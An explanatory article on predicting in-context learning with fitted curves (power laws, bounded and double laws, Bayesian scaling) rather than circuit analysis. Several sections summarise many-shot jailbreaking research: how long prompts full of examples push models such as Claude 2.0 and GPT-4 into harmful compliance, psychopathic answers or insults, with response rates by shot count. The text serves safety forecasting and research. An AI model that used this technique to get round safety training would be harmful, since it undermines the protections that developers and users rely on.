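# Predicting in-context learning with fitted curves instead of circuits

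## What is an in-context learning curve, and why fit one instead of tracing circuits?

A language model is a program that reads a text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but material in the prompt can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. This change is called in-context learning. In most experiments, the material consists of worked examples, called shots, and n is the number of shots.

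A prompt can ask a model to label film reviews POS or NEG, show it a few labelled reviews and end with an unlabelled one. If the example labels are swapped, so that favourable reviews carry NEG and hostile ones POS, a model that goes by the labels' ordinary meaning will still answer POS to a new favourable review, while one that goes by the examples will answer NEG. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights. With no examples, 90.4% of its answers on one set of reviews matched the labels' ordinary meaning. After eight examples with swapped labels, only 47.4% did, and the other 52.6% followed the swapped labels.

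Krishna Kumar concluded that prompting cannot make models of this size redefine their labels, but eight shots is a short prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave the same model a similar task, using sentences about finance and three rotated labels. The model learned to use the rotated labels, though it needed many more shots than on their other tasks. The two data sets differ, so the second result does not strictly refute the first, but it shows how much the conclusion can depend on the number of shots tested.

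An in-context learning curve plots a measure of a model's behaviour against n, the number of examples in the prompt, instead of measuring it at a single value of n. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical reason to predict the curve's shape. Someone who has tried a task with a few shots could then decide whether hundreds are worth trying.

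### What the vertical axis can show

Researchers plot three different quantities, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge the results.

One is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a specified answer. The experimenter fixes an answer beforehand, reads off the probability that the model gives it after n shots, and takes minus the natural logarithm. An average over many draws of shots and questions gives one point of the curve:

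NLL(n) = average of −ln P(answer | n shots, question)

A lower NLL means the answer is more likely. The model's probability for an answer of several tokens is the product of the token probabilities, so the answer's NLL is the sum of the token NLLs and can become very large. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.37, has an NLL of about 100, which corresponds to a probability of about 4 × 10^(-44). A high NLL does not necessarily mean the behaviour is rare, because it covers only one wording and the model may well produce the same content in other words.

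This difficulty mostly disappears when the answer is one word. Bigelow and colleagues used yes-or-no questions and obtained the probability of each answer from the model's scores for the two tokens. Here the probability of the answer is practically the probability of the behaviour, and the curve can run from near 0 to near 1.

The third option is to have the model write answers, have a person or a classifier judge each one, and plot the share that shows the behaviour. This sampled rate comes closest to what a user would see. It also takes the most computation of the three, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, because one pass through the network gives the probability of a specified answer, while a rate requires many complete answers.

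The probability of an answer is e raised to the power of minus its NLL. The last column below shows the chance that a tester who samples 100 answers sees the specified answer at least once.

| NLL | Probability of the answer | Chance of at least one in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | practically certain |
| 0.7 | 50% | practically certain |
| 2.3 | 10% | practically certain |
| 4.6 | 1% | 63% |
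| 6.9 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 9.2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 11.5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Suppose the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer falls from 11.5 with no shots to 9.2 with five and 6.9 with twenty. The answer has become a hundred times more likely, but a tester who samples 100 answers at each of the three points will still record 0% at all three about nine times in ten. Each sampled answer either shows the behaviour or does not, while the underlying probability varies continuously, and on a log scale a tenfold change is the same size however small the probability is. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) chose log-probabilities for this reason in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. At still lower probabilities, sampling becomes impractical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between 10^(-5) and 10^(-9) as beyond its computational reach.

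Log-probabilities can be used only if the developer exposes them. Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison because log-probabilities weren't available for those models.

### What a circuit account offers

A curve describes what a model does but not how it does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by studying their internal parts. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a strict definition, under which an explanation of this kind has to trace a step-by-step causal chain, so statistical correlations and general laws do not qualify. A fitted curve does not meet this definition either.

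The most important parts of the network here are attention heads. At each position in a text, a head selects some earlier positions and carries information forward from them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses "circuit" to mean a group of heads that work together across layers, in which an earlier head writes something into the network's running state and a later head reads it. More broadly, a circuit account is any explanation of behaviour in terms of named components and the connections between them.

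The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Say a text mentions "Ada Quill" and, some pages later, reaches "Ada" again. Two heads produce the continuation. At the position of "Quill", a previous-token head has already stored the information that the token before was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head finds the position with that record and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. The course notes *Interpretability* credit the circuit to work by Olsson and colleagues in 2022 and present it as the mechanistic basis of in-context learning.

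A circuit account like this can suggest experiments that a fitted curve cannot. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion stayed above chance but lost much of its accuracy. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect. So at least the small models rely on induction heads for this task.

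It is less clear how far the finding applies to ordinary prompts. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations encode the task as a whole, in 12 language models. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, and more so in larger models. But many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

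### The missing number

The induction account implies that the swapped label becomes more likely with more shots, because there are more matching examples to copy, but it does not tell us how likely the label is after 10, 100 or 1,000 shots. Silencing heads does not give us those probabilities either. It shows which parts of the model the behaviour needs at the tested prompt length, and those parts may be quite different at ten times that length.

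Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that mechanistic interpretability "remains largely a qualitative science". They think this is natural because functions that carry meaning are hard to describe mathematically. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's insides must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. Theirs is a position paper, and the four families do not include circuit tracing. But they also criticize causal interventions in general because the same intervention often fails to produce the same shift on similar inputs, and this criticism is relevant to circuit work.

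Circuits also have measured shortfalls. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a circuit can approximate a model's average performance on a task well but still be a poor fit on any individual input. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports that hand-built circuits, and most automatically extracted ones, preserve much of a model's correct behaviour but fail to account for its errors. This matters to anyone worried about lapses, because developers would usually consider a lapse an error.

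The gap has begun to narrow in 2026. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tracked one circuit in three small models as shots were added, and found that its layout stayed the same while the signal through it grew. When the researchers inserted activations from a 10-shot prompt into a run without shots, accuracy rose from 1% to 56%, which is the right kind of magnitude. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) acknowledges covering only two-class labels, at most twelve shots, and three models of three to four billion weights. There have also been several attempts to tie curves to components, but these need the curves first.

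### Fitting the behaviour directly

The alternative is a phenomenological model, a formula fitted to behaviour that makes no claim about the parts that produce it. Kepler's laws are the classic example in physics. They described the shape and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton's theory of gravitation explained them. Simon and colleagues, who write about training rather than prompts, call this approach "top-down", in contrast to theories that start from first principles. They warn that most aggregate statistics of a neural network follow no simple general law, or at least seem not to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

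A formula for an in-context learning curve typically has a handful of adjustable numbers, which an experimenter can set from the model's outputs alone. The same formula can therefore be used for models with very different internals. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gave flipped-label tasks to models that rely on attention heads, to state-space models, which have none, and to hybrids of the two. All of them learned the new labels with qualitatively the same learning curve, although the attention models gained the most from added shots. Since different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, researchers can't identify the mechanism from the shape.

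*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls accurate prediction in new situations difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding the model's internals. This is a serious objection to curve fitting, and it may well be right for new kinds of situations. But a forecast from a fitted curve relies on a narrower assumption, that the trend will continue when the same model gets more shots in the same kind of prompt. If the topic of the examples changes or the developer retrains the model, the old fit alone is no reason to trust the forecast.

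The least demanding use of a formula is description, in which the experimenter fits it to the whole measured curve and checks how closely it passes through the points (interpolation). Forecasting is harder, because the experimenter fits the formula only to the early part of the curve and then compares its continuation with measurements that the fit never used (extrapolation). A formula that describes a curve well may still forecast it badly. For example, a curve that keeps falling and one that levels off towards a floor can both pass through an NLL of 6 at one shot and 3 at ten, and stay within 0.3 of each other in between. At 200 shots, the answer's probability may be 29% on the first curve and 11% on the second.

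An intervention changes something other than n, such as the amount of safety training or the strength of activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Predicting its effect requires a formula that also specifies which of its numbers will change and by how much. Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it at some steering strengths and predicting behaviour at strengths they had left out.

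Forecasting is the most pressing of these uses for safety, because a behaviour that is absent at 5 shots may be common at 200. Anil and colleagues studied many-shot jailbreaking, which gets a model to do something it would normally refuse by filling the prompt with examples of it. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the method failed completely at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. A developer who had tested only short prompts would have recorded a success rate of zero and might have released the model on that evidence. Prompts this long had only recently become possible, as the longest text a model could take in grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. Bigelow and colleagues also warn that behaviour may shift suddenly once the prompt passes some threshold length, so a tester who samples answers only from shorter prompts may see almost no sign of the change.

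## What does the power law say, and what was measured?

The formula that Anil and colleagues fitted to their jailbreaking curves is a power law plus a constant:

NLL(n) = C n^(-α) + F

The experimenter adjusts C, α and F until the curve passes as close as possible to the measured points.

C is the intercept. With one shot, n^(-α) equals 1, so the curve starts at C + F. The exponent α determines how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the part of the NLL above the floor by 2^(-α), so with α = 0.5, a doubling removes about 29% of that part and a fourfold increase removes half. F is the floor, the value the NLL approaches as n grows. If F is 1, the answer's probability stays below 37% however many examples the prompt contains.

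The formula is undefined at zero shots because n^(-α) becomes infinite. Anil and colleagues still treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the behaviour is without any examples, which is convenient but imprecise.

### Straight lines and bent ones

If F is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln NLL = ln C − α ln n

Without a floor, the power law is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. With a positive floor, the slope at any point is −α multiplied by the share of the NLL that lies above the floor. That share shrinks as n grows, so the curve gradually flattens.

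The table shows both cases for the invented values C = 8 and α = 0.5. The probabilities are geometric means over questions because the NLL is an average of logarithms.

| Shots | NLL, F = 0 | Probability | NLL, F = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 9 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 3 | 5% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 1.5 | 22% |

Each row has four times as many shots as the one before. Without a floor, the NLL halves from each row to the next, so the steps are equal on a logarithmic axis. With a floor of 1, it falls by 44%, then 40%, 33% and 25%.

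A developer will usually want to know how many shots it takes to reach some target NLL, T. Solving the formula for n gives

n = (C / (T − F))^(1/α)

A probability of 50% corresponds to T = 0.69. With C = 8, α = 0.5 and no floor, reaching it takes 133 shots. Doubling C raises that number to 533, while halving α instead raises it to about 17,700, the square of 133. A modest error in the exponent can therefore change a forecast more than a large error in the intercept.

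The floor, F, is harder to estimate from short prompts, which are often all a forecaster has. A floor of 0.3 would move the first point of the curve only from 8 to 8.3, but it would raise the number of shots needed to reach the target from 133 to 414. With a floor of 0.69 or higher, no number of shots would reach it.

### The jailbreaking measurements

Anil and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and Mistral 7B. Most experiments used only Claude 2.0.

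The researchers studied three kinds of undesired behaviour. The first was compliance with harmful requests, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second was showing malevolent traits, such as psychopathy and narcissism, in answers to yes-or-no questions. The third was insulting a user who had asked something harmless.

The yes-or-no questions were the only test that all five models took. With around 128 shots, every one of them gave the psychopathic answer nearly all the time. Claude 2.0 passed a 50% rate of insults at about 8 shots and 90% at 256. Harmful requests needed longer prompts, as these response rates for Claude 2.0 show:

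| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A classifier judged the responses, and it had agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test cases. All the rates are multiples of 1/256, so the 0.4% at 8 shots probably represents a single response. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens, although the rate for discrimination rose by only three percentage points with the last increase in prompt length.

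The power law describes the NLL, not these rates. On log-log axes, the NLL curves of all five models became straight once there were enough shots, but the early part of the curve needs a different formula. The evidence is best for the yes-or-no questions, where the NLL fell by several powers of ten, because a straight line over such a wide range rules out many formulas that would also look straight over a short one.

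The fits call for caution for two reasons. First, Anil and colleagues got many points of the curve from a single pass through the network, which gives the NLL of every answer in a long prompt, each conditional on what precedes it. Points at different n therefore share most of their data, which reduces the scatter but adds some bias, and makes the curves look smoother than separate measurements would. Second, the curves have no error bars. Anil and colleagues argued that, with a fixed amount of compute, showing the same trend on many data sets was more useful than measuring one precisely. That is reasonable for establishing the trend, but without error bars readers can't judge whether two fitted exponents really differ.

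Anil and colleagues also tested whether the pattern was peculiar to jailbreaking by running six ordinary benchmarks of logic, common sense and factual knowledge: LogiQA, TruthfulQA, Winogrande, TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and CREAK. They used the base model from which Anthropic developed Claude 2.0, before any training as an assistant. The NLL of the target answers followed power laws on all six. The researchers took this as some evidence that jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as other in-context learning, and added a toy model of attention that also yields a power law. Curves of the same shape are only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, but if the mechanisms are shared, developers will find it hard to prevent jailbreaking without damaging other in-context learning.

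### What the NLL of a long answer measures

The NLLs for the harmful requests were about 400 to 560 because the answers were long. Yet at 64 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with about a third of the requests in three of the four categories.

The two results are compatible because the NLL of a specified answer has two parts:

NLL = −ln P(comply) − ln P(this wording | comply)

The first part reflects how likely the model is to comply, and the second reflects how likely it is, once it complies, to use this exact wording. For deception, compliance rose from 1.2% at 8 shots to 36.7% at 64. If every request had the same probability of compliance, the first part would have fallen from about 4.5 to 1.0. The NLL curves for long answers fell by tens of units, and much of that fall probably came from the second part, since examples also show a model the length, tone and layout of the expected answers. The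 split is only approximate, because a few requests that the model was almost certain to refuse would weigh heavily in the average of the first part.

Wording also affects the floor, F, which should be large for long answers because even a model that always complies spreads its probability over a huge number of possible wordings. Leaving F out of the fit distorts the exponent. For example, the curve 100 n^(-0.5) + 400 falls from 500 at one shot to 412.5 at 64 shots. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes has a slope of about −0.05, a tenth of the true exponent. Exponents from one-word answers and long answers are therefore comparable only if the fits account for the floor properly.

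In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) replicated the power-law relationship on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 48 shots, before studying how to train against the behaviour. They used the average NLL per token, which removes the effect of length but not of wording. The curves were shallow, and on the insult data each doubling of the shots lowered the NLL per token by no more than about 3%. Even so, the model mostly resisted at 4 shots and was highly susceptible at 48, so a small change in this measure can accompany a large change in behaviour. Panickssery also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent, but the model is open and anyone can repeat the test.

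The same difficulty affects one of the more interesting results in the original study. Anil and colleagues changed the formatting of the examples in three ways and measured the insult curves again. The intercept changed substantially but the exponent stayed about the same, so the curves were roughly parallel on log-log axes. If there is no floor, parallel lines mean that a change of format multiplies the number of shots needed to reach any target by the same factor. The four categories of harmful requests also had similar exponents, despite their different content.

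The insult curves are weak evidence that the model sets the exponent and the prompt sets the intercept. Their NLLs lay roughly between 120 and 140, and over such a narrow range, without error bars, a moderate difference in slope would be hard to detect. If most of the fall in NLL reflects wording, the parallel lines may also show that models pick up a style of answer at the same speed in any format, which is less relevant to safety.

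### Larger models and the double law

Anil and colleagues then fitted a separate power law to each of five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. On many tasks, the larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer shots to reach a given probability. In the invented example above, raising the exponent from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the number of shots needed for a 50% probability from about 450 to 133. Anil and colleagues warned that larger models might be more vulnerable because they need fewer shots.

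In an appendix, they proposed a formula that also covers the early part of the curve, the bounded power law:

NLL(n) = C (1 + n/n_c)^(-α) + F

The new number n_c marks roughly where the curve turns from nearly flat to steadily falling. At zero shots the NLL is C + F, a finite value, so here the intercept does describe behaviour without examples. When n is much larger than n_c, the 1 hardly matters and the formula becomes an ordinary power law with the same exponent. With C = 8, α = 0.5, n_c = 4 and no floor, the NLL is 8 at zero shots, 7.2 at one, 5.7 at four, 1.9 at 64 and 1.0 at 256. It falls by only a tenth from zero shots to one but nearly halves from 64 to 256. On log-log axes such a curve becomes straight only at larger n, as the measured curves did.

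The bounded law fitted the psychopathy questions well for models of several sizes from an older family, even at small n. Anil and colleagues conceded that it might do so simply because it has one more adjustable number than the plain law. They found a better argument for it in two ordinary benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There a single formula covered all the sizes at once, up to 52 billion weights:

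NLL(n, N) = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(-α_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(-α_N)

This is the double law, where N is the number of weights in the model. Its first term is the bounded power law without the floor, and its second is the floor, which now depends on the model's size. All models in the family share the same six constants, so the fit can't be adjusted for each model.

Under the double law, a small model given many examples can match the NLL of a larger model given few. This works only if the target NLL is above the small model's floor, the level it can't get below however many examples it is given.

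It also implies that shots lower the NLL by the same amount in every model, with the same exponent α_n, because model size appears only in the second term. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that larger models have larger exponents.

Part of the disagreement may come from the fitting. Suppose two models share the term 8 n^(-0.5), but the larger has a floor of 1 and the smaller has a floor of 4. Between 4 and 64 shots, NLL falls by 3 for both models, from 5 to 2 for the larger and from 8 to 5 for the smaller. On log-log axes, however, the average slope is −0.33 for the larger model and −0.17 for the smaller. A power law fitted without a floor would therefore give the larger model about twice the exponent, even though both models' NLL falls by the same amount as shots are added.

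This can't be the whole explanation, because the double law failed on the psychopathy questions. The bounded law still fitted each model there, but the models did not share the same constants apart from the floor. So size seems to affect learning from examples on some tasks and not on others, and nobody can yet predict which. The two findings also come from different families of models, so the comparison is less direct. The failure is unfortunate for safety, because psychopathy is the only undesired behaviour on which Anil and colleagues report testing the double law, and a developer would need this kind of formula to predict a large model's behaviour from tests on small ones.

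### Power laws for ordinary text

Researchers had found power laws in context length before anyone studied them in the number of shots. A language model predicts every token of a text, so one can average its loss, the NLL of the actual next token, separately for each position. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that the loss falls as a power of the position in models that read up to 1,024 tokens. Larger models also improved faster over the first tokens. The study suggested that the pattern may come from correlations in language that fade as a power of distance, or from the network and the way it learns.

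*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives some support to the first. The loss followed a power law plus a constant for language, and for video when measured frame by frame. Images, predicted pixel by pixel, did not follow this pattern, as the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how fast uncertainty about the next token declines as more of the preceding text becomes available. The fitted exponents were consistent across types of network, which also suggests that they come from the language.

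The size of the model still seems to matter. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, extended Meta's Llama 2 models to contexts of up to 32,768 tokens and fitted the loss with

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

where c is the length of the context in tokens. This is the same formula in other letters, with β as the exponent and γ as the floor. For the model with 70 billion weights, a doubling of the context removed about 30% of the loss above the floor, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5. Larger models had larger exponents. Since these fits include a floor for each size, the explanation from neglected floors does not apply here, and the result is better support for an effect of size than the plain power laws are.

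In *LLMs Learn Governing Principles of Dynamical Systems*, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 sequences of numbers generated by random and chaotic processes and had it predict how each would continue. The loss fell as the sequences got longer, and they fitted an exponent to each curve. They believed that earlier scaling laws had concerned only training, although the 2020 results on token position already described an effect of context. Their data are useful because the experimenter knows the true rule behind each sequence. The model could improve only by inferring that rule, whereas later tokens in ordinary text may be easier to predict for other reasons.

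None of these studies counts examples of a task (shots), and a token of running text is not equivalent to one. They do show that power laws in context length are common, so the jailbreaking curves needed no special explanation. The image results show that such power laws are not universal.

### Newer models

The most recent fits come from *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026), which tested two commercial video generators, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. The main task was to recolour a picture by an unusual rule that swaps and shifts the colour channels. The prompt always stated the rule in words and contained up to ten worked examples. Without examples, Omni's output was no closer to the right picture than the unedited original was.

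The first example reduced the error substantially. Hochlehnert and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor to the errors from one example to ten, and it explained 86% of the variance on logarithmic scales. Each doubling of the examples reduced the error by 5.9%, an exponent of about 0.09. If that rate continued, halving the error would take more than 2,000 times as many examples. The error is a difference in pixel values, not an NLL, so the exponent can't be compared with those for language models. The statistical test compares the fit only with a flat line, so many other falling curves would pass it too.

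A power law did not fit several of the other tasks well. On a test in which a ball rolls over obstacles into one of three containers, the error was lowest at two or three examples and then rose. A power law with a positive exponent can only fall, so no choice of C, α and F will reproduce this curve. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that the models mix up material from different examples, or that extra examples leave less of the frame for the question.

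Language models can show reversals too. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the rate of harmful responses from Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models rose, fell and rebounded as prompts grew to 128,000 tokens. This does not refute the power law for NLL, because response rates and NLLs can move differently. For the same reason, a forecast of one should not be read as a forecast of the other.

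*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) combined prompt length and training compute in a single formula for performance on ordinary tasks. When fitted only to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, the formula predicted performance on longer prompts well, with errors of 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common-sense reasoning and 0.006 for translation.

The language-model NLL curves described so far all come from models released by 2024. Models from 2025 and 2026 often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the older curves may not predict their performance well. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, note that earlier work on many-shot scaling dealt mainly with tasks that need no reasoning. In their experiments, which included reasoning models, the choice and order of the examples mattered. Reordering the examples so that the ideas progressed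 more smoothly raised accuracy on one mathematics task by up to 5.42 percentage points with 64 examples. The power law has no term for order, so it gives the same forecast for two prompts that contain the same 64 examples in different orders.

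## How does Bayes' rule give a learning curve?

Anil and colleagues looked for a formula that fitted their measurements, whereas Arora and colleagues derived one from the hypothesis that in-context learning is inferring from the prompt which task produced it. The best-known version of this hypothesis comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021).

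Most documents keep to one subject and one format. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so recognising that a text is a biography helps a model predict what comes next. Xie and colleagues argued that training on such documents teaches a model to infer a hidden concept, which is whatever determines how the whole document continues. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" differs from ordinary text, because biographies don't switch from person to person. But its examples share a concept, and a model that infers it will answer "Polish".

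Xie and colleagues proved that a model can infer the concept shared by the examples in its prompt if it meets two conditions. The model must reproduce the statistics of its training text exactly, and each example must carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion from the odd jumps between examples. If the right concept is also distinct enough from the others, every wrong concept becomes exponentially less likely as the number of examples grows.

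### Deriving the formula

Bayes' rule revises the probabilities of competing hypotheses using new evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In the derivation of Arora and colleagues, the hypotheses are tasks. Each task T_m has a prior ρ_m, its weight before any examples, and a likelihood, the probability it gives to the examples. After a set of examples D, Bayes' rule gives the task's new weight, the posterior:

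P(T_m | D) = ρ_m P(D | T_m) / Σ_j ρ_j P(D | T_j)

An ideal learner does not have to settle on one task. Its probability for the next example is an average over all tasks, weighted by their posteriors:

P(next | D) = Σ_m P(T_m | D) P(next | T_m)

So far this is textbook statistics, and the number of shots does not appear. To bring it in, Arora and colleagues assumed that all examples in the prompt are identical. If task T_m gives the example a probability P_m, it gives n copies a probability of P_m^n, and the next-example probability becomes

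P(n) = Σ_m ρ_m P_m^(n+1) / Σ_m ρ_m P_m^n

The numerator has one more power than the denominator because it includes the next example.

This is a drastic simplification, since no useful prompt repeats one example. Arora and colleagues defend it by noting that other formulas, such as the power law, also describe only average behaviour. But the average curve over prompts whose examples differ in strength may not have the same shape as the curve for any single prompt.

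The derivation also treats each example as one piece of evidence, but real examples consist of several tokens, and some are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced n with κn, where κ is an efficiency fitted to the data. With κ = 0.1, ten examples count as much as one does for the ideal learner.

Under each task, the examples of every other task can have a different probability, so the number of adjustable values grows quickly with the number of tasks, reaching 31 for five tasks. Arora and colleagues reduced this to 16 by using one probability per task for the examples of all the other tasks.

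For one behaviour and one alternative, the formula is

P(n) = [ρ (P+)^(κn+1) + (1 − ρ) (P-)^(κn+1)] / [ρ (P+)^(κn) + (1 − ρ) (P-)^(κn)]

Here ρ is the prior of the task that the examples come from, P+ is the probability this task gives to each example, and P- is the probability the alternative gives to it. The posterior odds, the ratio between the two tasks' posteriors, take a simpler form:

posterior odds = (ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (P+ / P-)^(κn)

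The logarithm of these odds is a straight line in n. Every shot adds the same amount to it.

### A worked example

In the earlier example of film reviews with swapped labels, we can assume that only two tasks could have produced the prompt. The label shown in the examples has a probability of 0.9 under the swapped task and 0.1 under the ordinary task. The swapped task has a prior of 0.001, and κ is 0.1. These values are invented.

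The prior odds are 1 to 999. Each example favours the swapped task by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, but because κ is 0.1, it takes ten shots to multiply the odds by 9. After 30 shots the odds are 729 to 999. They become even when 9^(0.1n) = 999, which gives

n = ln 999 / (0.1 × ln 9) ≈ 31.4

So the crossover point is at about 31 shots. The table shows the whole curve.

| Shots | Posterior of the swapped task | Probability of the swapped label | NLL |
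|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 10.7% | 2.23 |
| 20 | 7.5% | 16.0% | 1.83 |
| 30 | 42.2% | 43.8% | 0.83 |
| 40 | 86.8% | 79.4% | 0.23 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 88.7% | 0.120 |
| 60 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 0.107 |
| 80 | 99.998% | 89.998% | 0.105 |

The first ten shots raise the probability by less than one percentage point, while going from 20 to 30 shots raises it by 28. The posterior's log odds grow steadily, but while the posterior is tiny, even a ninefold increase hardly affects the average. The probability can't exceed 90%, because that is the probability a learner certain of the task gives the label.

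### How fast the curve levels off

Well past the crossover, every ten shots reduce the distance to the ceiling to about a ninth of its previous value. The NLL has a floor of −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and is 0.015 above it at 50 shots and 0.0017 above it at 60. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same reduction requires 81 times as many shots, so a curve starting at 50 shots would reach it at 4,050.

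Convergence is this fast because the list of possible tasks is short. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) analyses an ideal learner that faces several types of regression problem. The learner's uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially fast, and the remaining error depends on how hard the problem itself is.

How a Bayesian learner's error falls depends on its prior, as with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin can only have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, the learner soon identifies which, and its error shrinks exponentially with the number of flips. If every bias from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the learner's probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). When the coin always lands heads, this probability falls short of 1 by 1/(n + 2), so making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as many flips,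 as in a power law with an exponent of 1.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained two small transformers, the standard type of network behind language models, one on each kind of coin. Both closely followed the exact Bayesian prediction. On coins with a bias of 20% or 80%, the network trained only on those two biases did better than the other by 2.293 bits over 256 flips, where one bit is an NLL of 0.69. The exact calculation gives 2.290 bits.

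Measured power laws are therefore hard to reconcile with a Bayesian model that assumes two fixed tasks and equally strong shots, though they do not refute Bayesian learning in general. Bigelow and colleagues kept the short list of tasks but assumed that each further shot counts for less.

### What the fitted numbers are supposed to mean

Arora and colleagues want their constants to describe the model as well as the shape of the curve, which is all a power law's constants describe. The prior ρ should measure the probability the model assigns to a task before it sees any examples, and P+ how well it can perform the task once it assigns that task a probability near 1. P- should measure how probable the examples are under the alternative, and κ how much the model learns from each example.

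In the example, making the prior ten times smaller moves the crossover from 31 shots to 42. Halving the efficiency κ instead moves it to 63. So if a developer makes an unwanted behaviour a thousand times less likely a priori, the prompt that brings it back needs only about 31 more shots. Lowering κ stretches the whole curve along the shot axis.

These interpretations are reliable only if the fit includes data from long enough prompts. Suppose a second model has P+ = 0.5, a prior of 0.002 and κ = 0.137, with P- still at 0.1. Its curve stays within half a percentage point of the one in the table up to 20 shots, but levels off at 50% instead of 90%. A researcher with only short prompts could not tell whether a model knows a more likely task poorly or a less likely task well.

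### A check on data with a known prior

Nobody knows the true prior of a task in a model trained on web text, so Arora and colleagues first tested the interpretation on artificial data from a generator designed by Xie and colleagues. The generator consists of hidden Markov models, which jump at random between internal states and emit a token at every step. Each hidden Markov model has its own jump probabilities, so it serves as a task.

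Arora and colleagues generated training documents from five hidden Markov models, using each equally often, and trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on them. They then gave each network prompts made of short sequences from a single hidden Markov model and measured the probability it assigned to the correct last token of each new sequence. Networks with one or two layers showed no in-context learning. For the others, the law fitted about as well as the alternatives.

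The true prior of each task was 20%, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform. They were closer to uniform when the example sequences were longer. The efficiency κ also rose roughly with the length of the examples, as expected if longer examples carry more information.

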